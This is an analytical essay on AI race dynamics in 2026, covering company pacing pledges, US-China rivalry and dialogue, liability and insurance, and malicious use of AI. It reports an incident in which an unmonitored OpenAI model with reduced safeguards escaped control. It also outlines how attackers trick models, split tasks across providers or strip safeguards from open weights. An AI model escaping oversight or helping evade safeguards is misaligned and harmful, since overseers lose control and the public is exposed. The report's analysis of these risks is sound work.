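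The heads of OpenAI, Google's AI work and Musk's xAI agreed with Amodei within a day, Martin wrote in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* for the Council on Foreign Relations. Martin, a former US Treasury official, still thought a slowdown unlikely. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage, and both were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. AI stocks fell that week. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale, which suggests that the pressure from investors was real but could be resisted.

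The companies turned some of this into commitments over the next eleven weeks. On 28 September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce a structured safety document before continuing any frontier training that uses rewards. It was still working on a framework for this. On 16 November it brought in assessors from METR and three other outside organisations, as it explained in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

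Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei published the second essay. It paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and it is delaying the first and longest stage of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). It plans to publish a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*).

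Amodei wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times the 14 days Anthropic has accepted for itself. If both figures are sincere, the difference roughly measures how much restraint a company gives up because its rivals are not bound by the same rule. But the longer wait might be a bargaining position, or the 14 days might be a first attempt that Anthropic means to extend. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading that day, so investors did not seem to mind.

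### What the releases can show

Companies kept releasing new models throughout the autumn. Meta introduced Muse Wonder on 12 October. On 18 November Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Gemini 4 Neon ranked third overall, behind models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released since September.

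The October releases don't show that the calls for restraint failed. The September endorsements set no limit on releases, and Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies had also probably trained much of what they released in October before anyone agreed to anything. If a company slows its training in November, its releases may not slow until spring.

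The number of releases is also a poor measure of speed or care. Some releases mainly offer a lower price, as Neon did by doing coding work for about half the cost of its closest competitors. A company could test four versions of one model at the same time for eight weeks and release them at different prices, while a competitor that releases one model might test it for two weeks. To judge the pledges, outsiders would need to know how long each company tested its models, how much computing power it spent on safety, and whether it ever held a model back because of what the tests found. The embedded evaluators may be able to provide this information, if the companies let them publish it.

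The releases show that no company thought the danger was great enough to stop competing for customers. Anthropic came closest with its pause on general release at the end of November.

### Experiments with people

Experiments can vary competitive pressure while keeping other things the same, which the industry's history does not allow. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that trailing participants take more risks, but this is evidence about individuals. A company decides through managers, lawyers and safety staff, who may slow the response to falling behind or make it worse. Participants in a laboratory also don't have to live with a real disaster.

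Role-playing games are more realistic but harder to learn from. In Intelligence Rising, players run AI companies and governments over several simulated years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who led 43 of these games. It reports that races tended to destabilise the simulated world, and that players often reached international agreements which then came under strain. The evidence is limited to what the organisers noticed, and there was no comparison group that played without a race. Players may also have expected a race, because the game is about one.

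An older experiment on markets shows how easily such results can mislead. In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) offered people money to let a laboratory mouse die. About 46 per cent of people deciding alone accepted 10 euros or less, compared with 72 to 76 per cent of sellers bargaining in a market. This suggested that markets make people care less about harm to others. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir later got the same result but argued that the comparison was unfair, because the people in the market had decided repeatedly and the others only once. When they corrected for this, the evidence no longer showed that the market was responsible. The AI experiments need the same kind of check before anyone relies on them heavily.

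### A race to the top

Competition can also spread good practice, which Amodei calls a "race to the top." He tries to start one by asking candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, other companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

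There is some evidence that competition can raise safety standards. Within months of Anthropic's first safety policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and some companies now use filters like Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic also says these policies influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI brought in outside assessors about nine weeks after Anthropic committed to doing so, but in between, the White House had encouraged this step, and the Hugging Face incident had given OpenAI its own reasons to take it. It is equally hard to prove that competition raised standards or that it lowered them.

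Anthropic has also met voluntary goals despite competitive pressure. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company was almost three months early in finishing an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters. The goal was for the system to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for such weaknesses. Anthropic sets these goals and judges for itself whether it has met them, so its reports are weaker evidence than an outside audit would be.

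Amodei admits that the strategy works better for a company that leads, and that leading also speeds up the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers this close to a fatal objection. His *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards safety and one towards superintelligence. If the best safety practice anyone has is still inadequate, spreading it does not make up for reaching superintelligence sooner. Companies can also imitate bad examples. Williams and Freund worry that others will use Anthropic's February change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding the public risk reports that Anthropic introduced at the same time.

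### Which accidents companies have reason to prevent

Reputation, customers and the courts give companies much stronger reasons to prevent some accidents than others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout, distinguishes product accidents that mostly hurt the product's buyers from accidents that hurt outsiders. If a coding assistant deletes a customer's files, the customer can sue, leave for a competitor and warn others, so competition makes the assistant safer. Competition gives the company less reason to prevent deaths in an epidemic that somebody engineered with its model, because the people who die were probably never its customers.

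Liability also deters a company less when the possible harm exceeds what the company owns, because it cannot pay more than that. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its model will do $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, so a $500 million precaution that removes the risk is well worth it for society. But the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million. Even if courts worked perfectly, it would save $400 million on average by not taking the precaution.

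*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists other reasons to expect companies to neglect rare disasters. Safety research costs a lot upfront, and competitors can use the results without paying. A disaster like the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island would damage the reputation of the whole industry, so the company that prevents one gets only part of the benefit. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident, and companies may assume that governments would rescue them.

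Trout proposes that governments require the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably with a single specialised insurer that they own together. The insurer would lose money in a disaster, so it would have a reason to inspect its members, charge careless ones more and pay for safety research. But insurance can make companies less careful because someone else pays for the damage, and Trout accepts that insurers have often failed to prevent this. Insurers can also run out of money, and the damage from a disaster that killed millions would probably exceed any policy. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research.

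Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree about much, but both want to keep companies liable for the harm they do and think liability cannot ensure safety without regulation. That seems right for catastrophes, even if commercial pressure for reliability is growing as companies put AI agents in charge of important work.

### What the incidents of 2026 can show

At the time of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on its models to test their full hacking abilities, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Constantin reports that Pachocki said the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. Some people see the incident as proof that the race has made companies reckless, but a developer with no rivals could have made the same mistake.

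Competition may still have played a part. Continuous monitoring slows a company down, so a company that fears its rivals has a reason to believe it can do without it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded in July the team that assessed catastrophic risks, which OpenAI denies. Even if the report is right, it does not establish that disbanding the team contributed to the incident or that competition led OpenAI to disband it.

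Amodei notes that similar but less serious incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Shared competitive pressure could explain this, but so could a technical problem that nobody has solved. The number of incidents doesn't show whether competition is the cause either. A company that runs ten times as many agents as it did a year ago will have about ten times as many incidents even if it is just as careful, and a company that becomes more open will disclose more of them.

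Investigators could link the fatal Uber crash to competition because they learned why the engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The equivalent evidence for the Hugging Face incident would be that someone at OpenAI proposed monitoring the model and managers refused because it would delay them.

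## Whether the United States and China are racing, and whether winning would be safer

American companies and politicians often cite China as their reason not to slow down. That reason is good only if China is racing too, and if an American victory would be safer than both countries slowing down. It is hard to say whether China is racing, because "the AI race" can mean at least four contests. Companies compete for customers, armed forces adopt AI, governments fight over chips and industry, and one or both countries may be trying to build superintelligence first. The contest to build superintelligence is the most likely to produce a winner who can dominate everyone else, but a government can take part in the others without joining it.

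### Customers

The commercial contest is real and fairly close. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, cites Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. That figure predates the models American companies released in the autumn. The article also quotes the bank JPMorgan, which thought Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 had come close to the American frontier over the summer. They were free to download and cost much less to run.

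The US government wants its companies to stay ahead of China. After Amodei called for slower progress in September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies can regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that companies should be responsible for what they create, but that it was important to stay ahead of China. President Trump has gone further and called beating China the main thing that matters in AI, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

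China's national AI plan of 2017 also set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" plan of 2025 focuses more on use. It aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, targets a country could meet with models a year behind the best.

### Weapons

The American and Chinese armed forces both want AI. In 2023 the Pentagon started a programme called Replicator to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. China's 2019 defence white paper said "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed at a summit in Washington in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

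Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes Bessent describing a narrower agreement, that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". A drone that picks its own target would break the broader rule but might not break the narrower one, depending on what counts as major. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi said AI must always remain under human control, but does not mention weapons.

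Thorbecke calls this the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation. Even under the broader rule, each military could use AI to find targets and plan attacks at any speed, as long as a person approved the result.

### Chips

The United States is openly trying to hold China back on chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had used data centres abroad to run Nvidia chips without importing them. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses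 all access to chips abroad.

China can also put pressure on the United States. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs with export controls on rare earths, metals that electronics makers need. ABC News reports that the two countries were still negotiating over supplies in September 2026.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing in *Against racing to AGI* as acting mainly to reach artificial general intelligence before anyone else. A government that races in this sense avoids rules that slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors. Johnson's statement fits the first behavior and the chip rule fits the second. But the definition depends on motive, and a government that only wanted to keep good chips out of Chinese missiles, or to protect its companies' sales, might write the same rule. Chinese officials cannot tell which motive is behind the rule either, and they have to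 plan for the worst one.

### Superintelligence

The congressional commission that proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project in 2024 wanted it "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. That explicitly calls for a race, but the commission only advises Congress. The White House's AI Action Plan of 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls an American victory imperative. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which the founding order compared to the Manhattan Project, but the mission's stated purpose is to use AI to speed up scientific research.

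Official American talk of "super intelligence" is poor evidence of intentions, because Trump now uses the phrase to mean AI in general. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen with strong interest, but without defining it. They may have meant anything from chatbots to a machine that outthinks all of humanity.

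Some Chinese companies want to build superintelligence. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that artificial general intelligence was only a beginning and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. It is less clear whether the Chinese state wants the same. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, found in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that neither public rhetoric nor public evidence about investment and the concentration of resources supports the view that China is racing to build it. A crash programme would probably gather the country's scarce chips and best researchers in one place, but in late 2026 at least five Chinese companies were still building their own frontier models.

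Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought in 2025 that neither country was in a race to artificial general intelligence. They pointed out that governments invested relatively little in frontier systems, that researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and that many frontier models had open weights, which anyone could download and run. Low government spending is weak evidence that the United States isn't racing, because private companies there can pay for a race themselves. Open weights are better evidence, because a state that expected a model to determine who rules the world would be unlikely to let others have it. But the practice of releasing weights may be changing, since Alibaba has kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed.

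China has also begun to treat loss of control as an official concern. Thorbecke reports that the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which came out in September 2026, explicitly includes this risk, and that officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. Several companies have become more careful too:

- Tencent published an 81-page safety document for its Hy4 model, including tests of frontier risks by outsiders, which no major Chinese AI company had done before.
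- DeepSeek paid outsiders to assess whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control.
- Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Zhipu carried out security reviews and then released the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages.

They are starting from a low level. In an analysis Thorbecke cites of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, developers had published a safety report for only 3.6 per cent, or about 31. American companies have also shown that it is possible to take loss of control seriously and still race, and a government could do the same. Thorbecke argues more convincingly that the Communist Party is obsessed with control, so it has little reason to release machines that might weaken its control.

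The public evidence favours the view, which Rendall and colleagues share, that Beijing wants to lead in AI and its uses but has not yet committed to reaching superintelligence first. That evidence does not rule out a secret programme or a change of policy next year.

### Who tells the story of a race

Many people who talk about a race with China have something to gain from such talk. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, would both make more money with fewer rules. *Against racing to AGI* cites OpenAI's argument that rules on the use of copyrighted material would damage American prospects against China. It also quotes an Andreessen Horowitz essay that called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI".

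This claim is self-serving, but its parts about customers and chips are largely true. The part about Beijing sprinting towards superintelligence is weak, though it would best justify taking risks with safety. Johnson used the claim to reject a moratorium, while Amodei uses it to argue for stricter chip controls, on the grounds that a larger lead over China would leave room to slow down.

The story can also become true because people believe it. In the trust dilemma described earlier, a state races once it puts the chance that its rival is racing above one third. If officials in Washington start at 25 per cent, and years of speeches and company lobbying move them to 40, they have a reason to race although nothing has happened in China. Chinese officials then see that the United States really is racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that the story does harm even if China never responds by racing, because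 the mistrust it creates hinders cooperation.

### How a Chinese newspaper read the call to slow down

Some Chinese experts are suspicious of American motives, too. Four days after Amodei called for pacing, Global Times, which belongs to the Communist Party's main newspaper group, published Qi's article on the American debate. The three Chinese experts Qi interviewed thought that the companies asking for a slowdown and the officials refusing one both wanted to hold China down. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

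This view has some merit. In his essay, Amodei asked for restraint, but also for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival's outputs. To a reader in Beijing, a slowdown combined with measures to keep China behind looks a lot like an attempt to preserve the current ranking. Ma's prediction has held up less well, since Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed a stage of training.

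Zhou Mi, another of the experts, complained that Americans expect any country that gets ahead to treat them as harshly as they would treat it. The article is similarly uncharitable to Americans, because it excludes the possibility that anyone who asked for a slowdown was frightened.

Articles like this show which explanations a party newspaper is willing to print and which ones Chinese readers and junior officials are likely to see, but they are weak evidence of what the leadership believes or will do. Editors choose experts who agree with the party line, and a government may encourage harsh commentary at home to gain room for a compromise abroad. In this case, policy moved in the opposite direction. Ten days after the article appeared, China announced an AI dialogue with the United States, and by 28 September it was calling the dialogue an "important pathway", as reported in The Express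 Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

### The dialogue and the incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses, which is a reason for Washington to attend but also for China to say little. The first session took place in September, as part of the eighth round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

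At the Washington summit later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the American one has "Super Intelligence" wherever the Chinese one has "AI". Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

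Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides would use their next exchange to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. He said the dialogue as a whole was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The two presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen nine days later. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, and Xinhua's long account of the meeting has a single sentence on AI. It remains unclear whether officials held the separate exchange on testing that Bessent had promised, and neither government has announced a result from one.

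The incident channel could be useful even without any agreement on speed. If agents like the ones that escaped from OpenAI in July got into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for an American attack, and a quick explanation from Washington could stop Beijing from retaliating. The explanation would have to be believable, though, because a government that had ordered the attack would give the same one.

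Many practical questions were still open two months after the agreement. Berkowitz notes that nobody had said which incidents are serious enough to report or what a warning should contain. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, as of 17 November, there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A channel also helps only if someone answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

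### The case for racing

People who think superintelligence will be dangerous can still support a race, on the grounds that someone will build it and a careful country should get there first with time to spare. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that a country two years ahead could spend some of its lead on safety at the critical moment, while one two months ahead could not. *Racing to the Precipice* gives this some formal support, because the leading team in its model takes more precautions the further ahead it is.

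Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States would reach a dangerous level of AI in 36 months and China in 42. If the United States races and gets there in 24 months while China stays on schedule, it has an 18-month lead, so it can spend a year on safety and still finish six months ahead. But if China responds by racing and gets there in 28 months, the American lead shrinks to four months, and both countries have the dangerous system at least a year earlier. The argument for racing therefore works only if the leader can speed up without provoking its rival, or can slow the rival by other means. This is one reason its supporters tend to favor chip controls.

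A single American company also can't use the country's whole lead over China for safety work. If Anthropic were a year ahead of every Chinese developer but only three weeks ahead of OpenAI, slowing down would let OpenAI overtake it long before any Chinese developer could. Only a rule binding all the American companies could turn the country's lead into time for safety work. If companies were left to regulate themselves, as Johnson believes they can, they would leave that time unused.

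The other half of the case for racing is that losing could be terrible. Aschenbrenner thinks the free world's survival is at stake, because an authoritarian state with a decisive strategic advantage could end free elections everywhere and make its control permanent. Critics of racing sometimes give this fear too little weight. If racing raised the chance of a catastrophe by 10 percentage points and lowered the chance of such a regime by 20, racing would be the better choice for anyone who considers the regime more than half as bad as the catastrophe.

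### The case against, premise by premise

*Against racing to AGI* addresses people who care about their own country's interests. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the case for racing assumes that artificial general intelligence is feasible soon, that it gives whoever controls it a decisive advantage, that national security depends on who controls it, and that some rival is racing or will race. They do not dispute that it is feasible soon. They accept the other three assumptions at first, but later question whether it gives a decisive advantage and whether a rival is racing or will race.

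They work through their argument with a payoff table, changing one score at a time. A state that holds back while its rival races always scores 0. The last column shows what the scores imply for a state that is unsure about its rival.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Racing alone | Both race | Race if the chance that the rival races is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | Always race |
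| Count the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | Always race |
| Doubt the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0% |
| Add the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 67% |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the exact numbers, but the order in which they change them is informative. At the third stage, they say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in the strict sense, because racing is then as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. A state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should therefore still race. Only the last change alters this advice, so their argument depends on how much cooperation would achieve.

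**The dangers of a race.** A careful leader usually plans to solve alignment, so that its AI does what the leader intends. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something equally bad. Alignment would directly remove only one of them, a takeover by misaligned AI. A small group could still misuse an obedient system to seize power, a frightened rival could start a preventive war, a series of smaller disruptions could make society collapse, and people could gradually hand over control to AI because competition rewards it. Laws and treaties against these dangers take time, and faster chips would do little to speed them up.

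Supporters of racing answer that safety researchers need powerful models, both to study and to help with the work, so slowing AI down would slow safety research too. This is partly right, and it is why a total halt might achieve less than people hope. But if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of testing systems so that researchers can warn developers when one is too dangerous, and those warnings do little good if a country has decided it cannot stop.

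Being first to build advanced AI may not give a state a decisive advantage. If AI improves in small steps, a state might need to be many steps ahead to dominate its rivals, and they can catch up by copying or stealing. *Against racing to AGI* rates AI companies' security at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where only the top level would stop a determined effort by a leading state to break in. Military power also depends on large numbers of drones and other weapons, which take time to build even with better software.

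An intelligence explosion could quickly give one country a large lead, but AI would also be hardest to control during that period, and a state that lost control of its AI would have no advantage over anyone. Supporters of racing to win can reply that the leader might improve its security and keep its systems under control, and nobody can yet show that they are wrong.

Doubts that the winner would gain a decisive advantage strengthen the case against racing more than the table suggests. If winning brings less power, losing is less bad, but the score for holding back alone stays at 0 in the table. Raising that score to 0.5 in the last row would move the threshold from 67 to 80 per cent.

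The evidence on China's intentions favours the critics, at least for now. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens. They argue that no state is in that position, because its own restraint makes the rival less likely to race. In the last row of the table, a state that sees a 70 per cent chance that China will race should race too, but it should hold back if doing so would lower that chance to 50 per cent. Nobody knows how strongly Beijing would respond to American restraint, and the reaction in Global Times suggests that it would first suspect a trick.

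**The value of speed.** Supporters also point out that AI could cure diseases and make people richer, so every year of delay harms people. Critics can accept this and still think the delay is worthwhile, since a catastrophe would destroy those benefits too. Kreps makes a different case for speed, which she expects to shorten the uncertain period before artificial general intelligence and so bring clarity.

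Both governments could relax if they learned that AI gives nobody a decisive advantage, but if they learned that it gives the leader one, the state that was behind would have more reason to panic. Fast progress may not bring much clarity, because competitors in a race have good reasons to hide what they have built, and it takes longer to find out whether a new system is safe than to find out that it is powerful.

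Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that if AI promises a decisive advantage and states cannot cooperate, racing is one of the few ways left for a state to protect itself. They also admit that there are few concrete proposals for enforcing an agreement. They are still hopeful because rivals cooperated during the Cold War, and because much useful cooperation doesn't require states to limit the speed of AI development. For example, states could work together on safety techniques or on keeping dangerous systems away from criminals.

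The dialogue between the United States and China is of this easier kind. It could make accidents less likely to turn into crises, and it might spread better tests. But the score of 5 in the last row is based on cooperation that makes both countries much safer than they would be if they just didn't race, and by December 2026 they had not yet agreed on what counts as an incident.

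## What a malicious individual or small group can do with AI

Governments and companies racing to build frontier AI want to survive. Treaties, inspections and threats of retaliation rely on that wish, so they would not restrain someone willing to die to kill as many people as possible. Such a person also needs to succeed only once. The claim that competition is the larger danger therefore depends heavily on its fourth premise, that rogue actors can do much less harm or that others can contain them. AI may be weakening that premise by making rogue actors more capable and harder to contain.

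### A world that a few people could devastate

An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently and anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. The discovery couldn't be kept secret, because other physicists would make it too, and no government could confiscate all the glass and metal. Some people would then destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom, because of delusions, or to see what would happen.

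Bostrom's hypothesis is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population (more than a billion people) or an economic collapse of similar gravity. At present the police cannot reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary so widely that a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true.

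Easy nuclear weapons are only one of the four kinds of vulnerability that Bostrom describes.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | "Easy nukes" |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain from using their destructive power | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation |
| 2b | Many ordinary actors each gain from doing a little damage | Much worse global warming |
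| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody intended | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Rogue actors belong in Type 1, where technology makes destruction easier, and an AI race between states belongs mostly in Type 2a, where technology makes destruction more rewarding. Bostrom's example of Type 2a resembles the race models. If the Manhattan Project's leaders had calculated a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, they might still have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Under the hypothesis, either side of the comparison could be right, depending on which of these effects technology has.

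How easy an attack must be to threaten civilisation depends on how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people could make one small nuclear bomb in a year, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years. This is why most of the worry about AI and rogue actors concerns biology. A group that wants to kill a million people with bombs needs many bombs, but a disease can spread on its own.

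The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom's full remedy for Type 1 would be constant surveillance of everyone, so a government that acted on the hypothesis would do great harm if it were false. Bostrom also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone who needs it.

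### The arithmetic of many attempts

Even a tiny chance of success becomes worrying if enough people try. Suppose 1,000 groups want to cause a catastrophe and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance that all of them fail is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90.5 per cent, which leaves a 9.5 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Over ten years, that chance grows to 63 per cent. If AI doubled both the number of groups and each group's chance of success, the yearly figure would be 33 per cent.

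Both inputs are invented, and the answer depends almost entirely on them. With 100 groups and a 1 in 100,000 chance each, the yearly figure is 0.1 per cent. The higher figure, 9.5 per cent a year, is unlikely to describe the recent past. No small group has ever killed a million people, and at that rate the world would have had only a 5 per cent chance of going 30 years without such an attack. The higher figure is plausible for the future only if AI changes what these groups can do or how many there are.

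The calculation also assumes that each group's chance of success is independent of the others'. That is doubtful if all of them use the same AI model. Suppose no group has any chance in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth a new model without safeguards gives each a 1 in 1,000 chance. Each group's average chance is still 1 in 10,000 a year, but the average yearly chance of at least one success falls to 6.3 per cent. In that tenth year, however, the chance of two or more successful attacks is about one in four.

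The groups are not equally capable either. Ten groups with a 1 in 100 chance each produce a yearly risk of 9.6 per cent, almost the same as the original thousand, and police could remove the danger by finding those ten. The risk therefore depends less on how many angry people can use a chatbot than on whether the chatbot can make an incapable group capable.

### Building, using or stealing a model

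A lone malicious developer secretly building a private superintelligence is the least plausible version of the threat. Amodei said in 2024 that models then in training cost about $1 billion. A developer also needs huge numbers of scarce chips, a lot of electricity and a skilled staff, none of which is easy to hide. If better methods halved the cost every year, a model that cost $1 billion would still cost about $1 million ten years later. By then an attacker would almost certainly have found it easier to get a similar model from someone else.

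Using a company's model costs an attacker almost nothing by comparison, because others have already paid to develop it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words. For $200, a customer gets 5 million tokens, or several million words, from one of the most capable models in the world.

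The company keeps some control because the model runs on its computers. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter the model's inputs and outputs, and close suspicious customers' accounts. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions, is for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. An attacker can try to trick the model, buy access through an illegal reseller, or divide the work among several companies' models so that no company sees the whole plan.

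An attacker can avoid all these controls by getting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Stealing a frontier model's weights requires skilled hackers, and then expensive servers to run the model, so a state is better placed to do it than a small group. But downloading an open-weight model is legal and free. Whoever has the weights can, with modest skill and money, retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and its developer can't monitor how it is used or take it back.

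The remaining protection is the open-weight lag, the time it takes open models to match the ability of closed ones. The best open models are Chinese and are some months behind the frontier. Companies have been worried about misuse for much longer than that. Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, partly because trials had shown that its models could help beginners with plans for acquiring biological weapons. Given a lag of months, the best open models of late 2026 have very probably overtaken Opus 4 in general ability, and anyone who downloads them can remove their safeguards.

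Malicious users are therefore a far more serious threat than malicious developers. But even with access to a model, a user would need physical resources for most ways of killing a million people.

### Good intentions and the unilateralist's curse

A dangerous model can also reach the public through someone who means well. Suppose ten laboratories could each publish the weights of a model that would help terrorists. Each honestly assesses whether publication is safe, with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is about 40 per cent.

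Bostrom and the philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in 2016. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member in effect decides for everyone. In the example, a majority vote would reduce the risk to about 3 in a million, because at least six laboratories would have to make the same mistake. Real laboratories read the same research and would tend to make the same mistakes, so the benefit would be smaller.

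According to an overview by the education project AI Safety Fundamentals, a catastrophe from AI in general may similarly require harmful decisions from only a minority of developers, perhaps from a single one with good intentions. The overview treats misjudgement and competition as separate reasons for such decisions. A developer with no rivals could publish a dangerous model because it sincerely believes in open science.

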